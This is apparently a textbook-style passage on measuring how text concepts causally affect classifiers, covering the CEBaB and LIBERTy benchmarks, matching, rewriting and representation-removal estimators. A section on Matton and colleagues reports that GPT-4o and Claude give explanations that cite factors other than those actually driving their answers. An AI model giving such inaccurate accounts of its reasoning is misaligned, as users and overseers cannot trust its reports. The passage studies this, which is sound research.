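An auditor can look for treatments by studying how the classifier f behaves. She might read the letters that f scored wrongly and look for a pattern. Or she might use a tool such as SAEfarer, which shows how autoencoder features relate to a classifier's predictions and errors (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Suppose she notices that f gives low scores to urgent letters that mention a relative.

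The researcher needs a second sample even though the scores have no noise, because in any batch of letters some phrase will go with low scores by chance. She has to split the data by letter, or by template if the letters come from templates.

Splitting the data is less of a burden for her than for a researcher who studies clerks, because she can use all her letters for discovery and then have f score new ones from the same population. Studying f's errors takes more work, because she can recognize an error only if somebody has judged how urgent the letter really is. If f is wrong about 5 percent of letters, finding 100 new errors takes about 2,000 judgements. The new sample should also include letters that f scored correctly, so that she can check whether mentions of relatives are more common among the errors.

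An effect estimated on held-out letters can show that the pattern wasn't a coincidence of the first batch, but not that f responds to the concept. Suppose that f ignores relatives but gives letters about joint accounts 0.30 and all others 0.50. If 60 percent of the letters that mention a relative concern joint accounts, compared with 10 percent of the rest, the two groups have average scores of 0.38 and 0.48. The difference of −0.10 will persist in new samples, however large. As with the deadlines earlier, the auditor still has to adjust for the type of account or edit the letters.

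Concepts taken from f's own activations can also be circular. In the extreme case, she could define a concept as "present" whenever the number from which f computes its score is above average. Letters with this concept would have higher scores in any held-out sample, but she would have learned nothing about language. A feature from an earlier layer is less extreme, but f may still compute the score partly from it, so a strong held-out association is unsurprising and doesn't confirm the name she gave the feature.

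She can break the circle by writing down what the feature seems to mean before she opens the held-out letters. People who see neither the activations nor the scores then label those letters using her description. If the difference in scores disappears under their labels, the feature may still be important to f, but her description is wrong. If the difference remains, she has an ordinary treatment with a codebook, and the earlier methods for confounding and label error apply. She still can't claim to have found the concept that matters most to f. Wibisono and Wang acknowledge the same limit in their method. Its held-out intervals are valid for the feature it found, but they don't rule out another feature with a larger effect.

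## Tests on classifiers where the answer is known

A researcher can rarely check an estimate of how politeness affects clerks, but she can check an estimate of how it affects a classifier. She estimates the effect using only the letters that customers sent and the scores the classifier gave them, then runs the classifier on letters rewritten to change their politeness to see whether the estimate was right.

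### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. Crowd workers edited each review so that one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, and tried to leave everything else unchanged. In the paper's toy example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and the edit makes the waiter friendly. This produced 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the editor's goal.

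Both people and classifiers rated the texts, so the same edits let us measure a concept's effect on both. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive. The classifier is BERT, a language model trained to predict star ratings using only one version of each review.

| Aspect | Human raters | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
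| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the effects on human readers and on BERT as well aligned, and the aspects rank in the same order by effect size. But BERT reacted about 45 percent more strongly than readers did to a change in service, so effects on human readers are an unreliable guide to effects on a classifier trained to imitate them.

### Scoring an estimate

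BERT's output for a review is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. The true effect of an edit is the list after the edit minus the list before it. If x is the original review, x′ is the edited one and M(x) is the effect that an estimator predicts without seeing x′, the error is

(1/n) Σ Dist( f(x′) − f(x), M(x) ),

the average distance between the true and predicted effects over n pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, depends on both.

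Suppose a complaints classifier gives probabilities for low, medium and high urgency, and politeness changes them by +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4.

| Predicted effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, −0.2 (half the size) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| −0.2, −0.2, +0.4 (the reverse) | 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 (no effect) | undefined | 0.49 | 0.49 |

An estimator can score perfectly on one measure and be completely wrong on another. The last row is a useful benchmark because an estimator that always estimates "no effect" has an L2 error equal to the average size of the true effects.

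### Five estimators and one letter

Most of the estimators tested on CEBaB are versions of methods from earlier sections, with the classifier's output as the response. The example of letters with and without deadlines shows how they differ. In that example, f gave rude letters 0.40 without a deadline and 0.50 with one, and polite letters 0.35 without and 0.39 with. For a rude letter without a deadline, the true effect of making it polite is therefore 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05.

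The difference in means, which Abraham and colleagues call CONEXP, gives the biased −0.107 for every letter.

The S-learner is outcome regression on measured concepts. Here it predicts f's score from labels for tone and deadline. A linear model without interactions estimates an effect of −0.074, which is close to the average effect of −0.08 but too large for this letter, because the model assigns the same effect to every letter. The version in CEBaB uses logistic regression, so its predicted effects can vary somewhat from text to text.

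Feder, Oved and colleagues (*CausaLM*, 2020) proposed removing the concept from the classifier's internal representation instead of from the text. They train a second copy of the underlying language model on extra tasks. One task penalizes the copy if a predictor can still recover the concept from its representation. Another rewards it for retaining control concepts, which are correlated with the removed concept and might otherwise disappear too. They then train a new classifier on this representation to do the original task, and estimate the concept's effect as the new classifier's output minus the original's.

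If the removal erased all the information about tone from the copy but kept the information about deadlines, the new classifier would give every letter without a deadline the average for such letters, 0.37. The estimate would be −0.03, which is the effect of losing the information about tone, not the effect of writing politely. If the removal also erased the information about deadlines, every letter would get the overall average, 0.424, and the estimate would be +0.024, which has the wrong sign.

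Matching searches the file for a polite letter that resembles the rude one. If it matches on the deadline, it finds a letter with a score of 0.35 and gives the correct answer, −0.05. A language model can instead write the polite version, and this gives the correct answer if the model changes only the tone.

### The scores of 2022

The table shows the errors for BERT as a five-star classifier. INLP is an earlier method related to LEACE. It repeatedly finds a direction in the representation from which the concept can be predicted, and deletes that direction. "Random" is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

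| Estimator | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Matching on the four aspects | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Matching picks a real review at random from those with the desired aspect labels. Abraham and colleagues included it only as a simple baseline, but it beat nearly every other method. The S-learner had the lowest L2 error for all four classifiers they tested on the five-star task.

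These two estimators did better partly because they had more information. Both used the direction of the aspect's change and labels for all four aspects, which a separate model predicted from the text. The difference in means used only the direction, and CausaLM and INLP used neither. CausaLM and INLP are also designed to estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they are at a disadvantage when the change is from bad food to good food.

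The task also suits adjustment for measured concepts. Food, service, ambiance and noise probably account for most of what makes a short review favourable, so an analyst who adjusts for them has probably measured most of the confounders. A BERT model could also predict their labels well (an F1 score of 0.87 on the test reviews, where 1 is perfect). Nobody has a comparable list for complaints to a bank.

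Even so, the simple methods did not do very well in absolute terms. For an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, CausaLM had an L2 error and a norm difference of 0.76 each, and a cosine distance of 1.00. That combination arises only if the estimated effects are close to zero, so always estimating zero effect would have given an L2 error of about 0.76. The S-learner's L2 error was 0.73. Matching, which borrows a single matched review, had an L2 error of 0.86, worse than always estimating zero effect, though it got the direction right more often.

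### Generated texts and better matches

A single matched review also differs from the original in its wording, length and choice of dishes. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) tried two ways to improve on matching in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They had a language model rewrite the review, and they trained a representation for finding closer matches. They tested both methods on CEBaB with five classifiers, of which three were small fine-tuned models and two were versions of Llama 2 that received only instructions. The table shows the average of the three distances when the estimator uses one substitute text and when it averages over ten.

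| Estimator | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by a small model (T5) trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrites by ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrites by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained representation | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the four aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity-score matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

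Rewriting clearly performed best. Averaging over ten texts improved every method, and ten random matches gave a lower error than one match on the aspects. Much of the error for matching in the 2022 results was therefore noise from relying on one review.

Propensity-score matching did worse than choosing at random. Gat and colleagues use a review's full text to estimate the probability that it has the desired aspect value, but the text reveals that value. A model that reads the text well will give nearly every candidate a probability close to one, and the small remaining differences contain little information about the rest of the review. This is another case of the overlap problem, and it makes the matches useless.

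To train their representation, Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each training review, changing the concept of interest in some rewrites and something else in others. Training moves a review's representation closer to those of rewrites that change the concept and real reviews that have the same values for the other aspects. It moves the representation away from those of rewrites that change something else and real reviews with different values for those aspects. When the researchers added the human edits to the pool of candidates, the error fell to 0.09, so the representation could usually recognize a good match, but the ordinary pool of about 730 reviews seldom contained one.

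*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second model to imitate the classifier on both original and edited texts. Gat and colleagues object that this requires a new explainer for each classifier, whereas rewritten and matched texts work for any classifier.

They also introduced order-faithfulness, a weaker test than the error measure. An estimator passes if, whenever it ranks one concept's effect above another's, the true effect is also larger. They proved that estimates from approximate counterfactuals always pass and that purely correlational ones can fail. The proof assumes that the substitute texts get the same average prediction as the true counterfactuals. A rewrite that also softens the request would violate this assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that estimates based on a particular language model's edits will pass.

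### What a human edit can and cannot establish

The classifier's score for an edited review is exact, but it is less certain that the edit is the right one to score. CEBaB contains 176 pairs in which two people edited the same review with the same goal. The two versions' majority ratings were usually within one star of each other, but one star is about the average effect of improving the service. No estimator could predict which of the two edits the benchmark uses.

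Editors asked to remove any mention of an aspect often deleted the sentence about it, which shortened the review. They were also told to keep everything else the same, so CEBaB measures the effect of a narrow edit. A diner who had hated the food might also have been harsher about the waiter, and CEBaB does not capture that part of the effect.

Rewriting also succeeds partly because of how the benchmark defines success. Toker and colleagues argue that a language model and a crowd worker do the same thing when asked to change one aspect of a short review, so CEBaB gives higher scores to methods that imitate human editing. The scores fit this account, since the best estimator was the small model trained on human edits.

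### Texts from a known causal model

LIBERTy, by Toker and colleagues, replaces the editor with their causal model, a set of equations in which changing one concept also changes those that depend on it. GPT-4o writes the texts. There are three datasets, in which a classifier predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, predicts a disease from posts on a medical forum, and rates job applicants from personal statements.

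One interview is with a male nurse in a psychiatric department. When the researchers change the nurse's gender to female, the equations also change the department to intensive care. The equation for violence adds 0.5 for a man and 0.5 for each step up a scale of departments, on which psychiatry is one step above intensive care. The expected level of violence falls by one point, on a scale where 0 is none, 1 is verbal and 2 is physical. An edit that changed only the gender would lower it by half a point.

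For each dataset, the researchers gave the estimators 500 texts with the classifier's predictions, then tested the estimators on roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs. The classifiers were three fine-tuned models (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5) and two language models that received only instructions (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). All five date from 2024 or earlier. The table shows each estimator's average error and how often it put two effects in the right order, which guessing would do about half the time.

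| Estimator | Error, all models | Right order, all models | Error, DeBERTa | Error, Qwen 2.5 | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
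| Rewrites by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (disease dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.87 | – |

Every kind of matching outperforms rewriting, the reverse of the ranking from CEBaB. Toker and colleagues argue that this is because Gemini's edits reflect its own associations between concepts, while matched texts come from the process that generated the data.

This can't be the whole explanation, because matching on concept labels holds the other concepts fixed, including those that should change with the first, and it still beat the rewrites. GPT-4o wrote all the matched texts and Gemini wrote the rewrites, so a classifier trained on GPT-4o's prose may also have reacted to the change of style. Rewriting the original twice, as Reber and colleagues do, would help to test this, but the comparison did not include it.

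The choice of prompt may also have made rewriting look slightly worse. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applicants and chose the one that told Gemini which concepts could change, calling it the best. In their results, a simpler prompt that told Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and got the order right more often. Using it would not have changed the ranking, since the best matching method had an error of 0.35 on that dataset.

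The winning method also deserves some suspicion, because it pairs texts that have similar internal representations in a DeBERTa model that has learned the same task as the classifiers. An earlier section showed that adjusting for a classifier's own hidden state removes the effect, and matching can do something similar. For example, a matcher that looked for similar scores would pair the rude letter, which scores 0.40, with the polite letter with a deadline, which scores 0.39. It would then report an effect of −0.01 instead of −0.05.

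This did not happen on a large scale, since the method ordered 88 percent of the effects correctly for DeBERTa. A pool of only 500 texts may not contain a close match with the new concept value when the concept matters a lot, so part of the effect survives. If so, a larger pool could make the estimates worse. The method's advantage was largest for DeBERTa, which has the same architecture as the encoder, and small for GPT-4o, where the four matching methods had errors between 0.48 and 0.53.

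LIBERTy's true effects are exact for texts that GPT-4o writes from these equations, but they also reflect its writing mistakes. When 13 people read a sample, they found 94 percent of the intended concept values overall, but only 85 percent in the job applications.

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each classifier reacted to each concept. They conclude that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 react little to race, gender and age, probably because their developers trained them to. Their figures only partly support this. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any other model, and in the medical posts it reacted less than the others to general weakness, which isn't a sensitive attribute. These two models also never saw the training data, so they could not have learned the invented relationships.

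### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Users often ask a language model why it gave an answer, and Matton and colleagues test whether its explanations can be trusted. For each concept in a question, they measure the concept's effect on the answers by editing the question, and they measure how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence. They define the faithfulness of the explanations as the correlation between these two measures across the concepts in the question.

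Both numbers are noisy. Suppose an auditor asks a language model 50 times whether a rude complaint is urgent and gets 25 yeses, then asks 50 times about a polite version and gets 34. The share rises from 50 to 68 percent, but the change has a wide margin of error. Matton and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by pooling questions in a statistical model, on the assumption that concepts of the same category, such as those describing a person's identity, have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction.

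In a simplified version of the calculation, the estimate depends on how much tone matters in other complaints. If tone typically shifts the log-odds of a yes by 0.4 in those complaints, the estimated share for the polite version shrinks from 68 to about 59 percent. If the typical shift is 1.2, the estimate shrinks only to 66 percent. Pooling makes the estimates steadier, but it also makes an exceptional complaint look more like the others.

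They pool the correlations in a similar way, because a question may contain only three concepts. One question mentions a rich man checking the oven temperature for a bake sale and a low-income man asking for help with the measurements, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Concept | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
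| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question could not be decided, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's behaviour. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it frequently chose the man who asked for help, although his behaviour was as ambiguous as before. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes models cautious when a question mentions social identity. The three pairs of numbers have a correlation of −0.50, and the pooled score is −0.34 (90 percent interval −0.92 to 0.28).

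Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result for the same question shows a weakness of the faithfulness score. All three concepts had an effect of 0.03, so hardly anything in the question influenced its answers, but its faithfulness was 0.45. The score is a correlation, so it ignores the size of the effects, and here it depends on differences too small to appear in the rounded figures.

The table gives the scores for 30 questions from each of two datasets, with 90 percent intervals.

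| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social stereotypes | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical exam questions | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

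These effects have the usual weaknesses of measurements based on rewritten texts. GPT-4o made all the edits, including those for the questions it then answered itself. There was no paraphrase control, so some of the smaller effects may also be reactions to wording. An effect of 0.64 for a concept that no explanation mentions is too large to dismiss as a reaction to wording.

### Estimators missing from these comparisons

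Abraham, Gat and Toker and their colleagues compared few of the estimators that researchers developed to study human readers. They included outcome regression, as the S-learner, and used propensity scores once, for matching. They did not include TextCause, Gui and Veitch's pair of predictions, masking, Imai and Nakamura's deconfounder, Text-Transport or the corrections for label error. The developers of these omitted methods mostly tested them on simulated responses, which have known effects but come from simple formulas rather than trained classifiers.

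One obstacle is that the benchmarks mainly score predictions for individual texts, while most of these methods estimate an average effect. A method could get the average effect of good food right and still have a large error on CEBaB, because it predicts the same effect for every review. Abraham and colleagues also define an error for average effects but don't use it to compare methods. The obstacle is smaller for TextCause and Imai and Nakamura's method, since both predict a response to each text with and without the property, and the difference estimates the effect for that text.

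Another difficulty is that LIBERTy gives each estimator only 500 texts, whereas Gui and Veitch used 10,685 reviews and Imai and Nakamura's simulations used 4,000 biographies. LIBERTy could be enlarged by paying for GPT-4o to write more texts from its equations. The choice of benchmark matters more than the number of texts for testing the method of rewriting twice. On CEBaB, both rewrites would come from a language model, while the reference is a person's edit of another person's review. A high error could therefore mean either that the estimated effect was wrong or that the classifier reacts to the difference in style.
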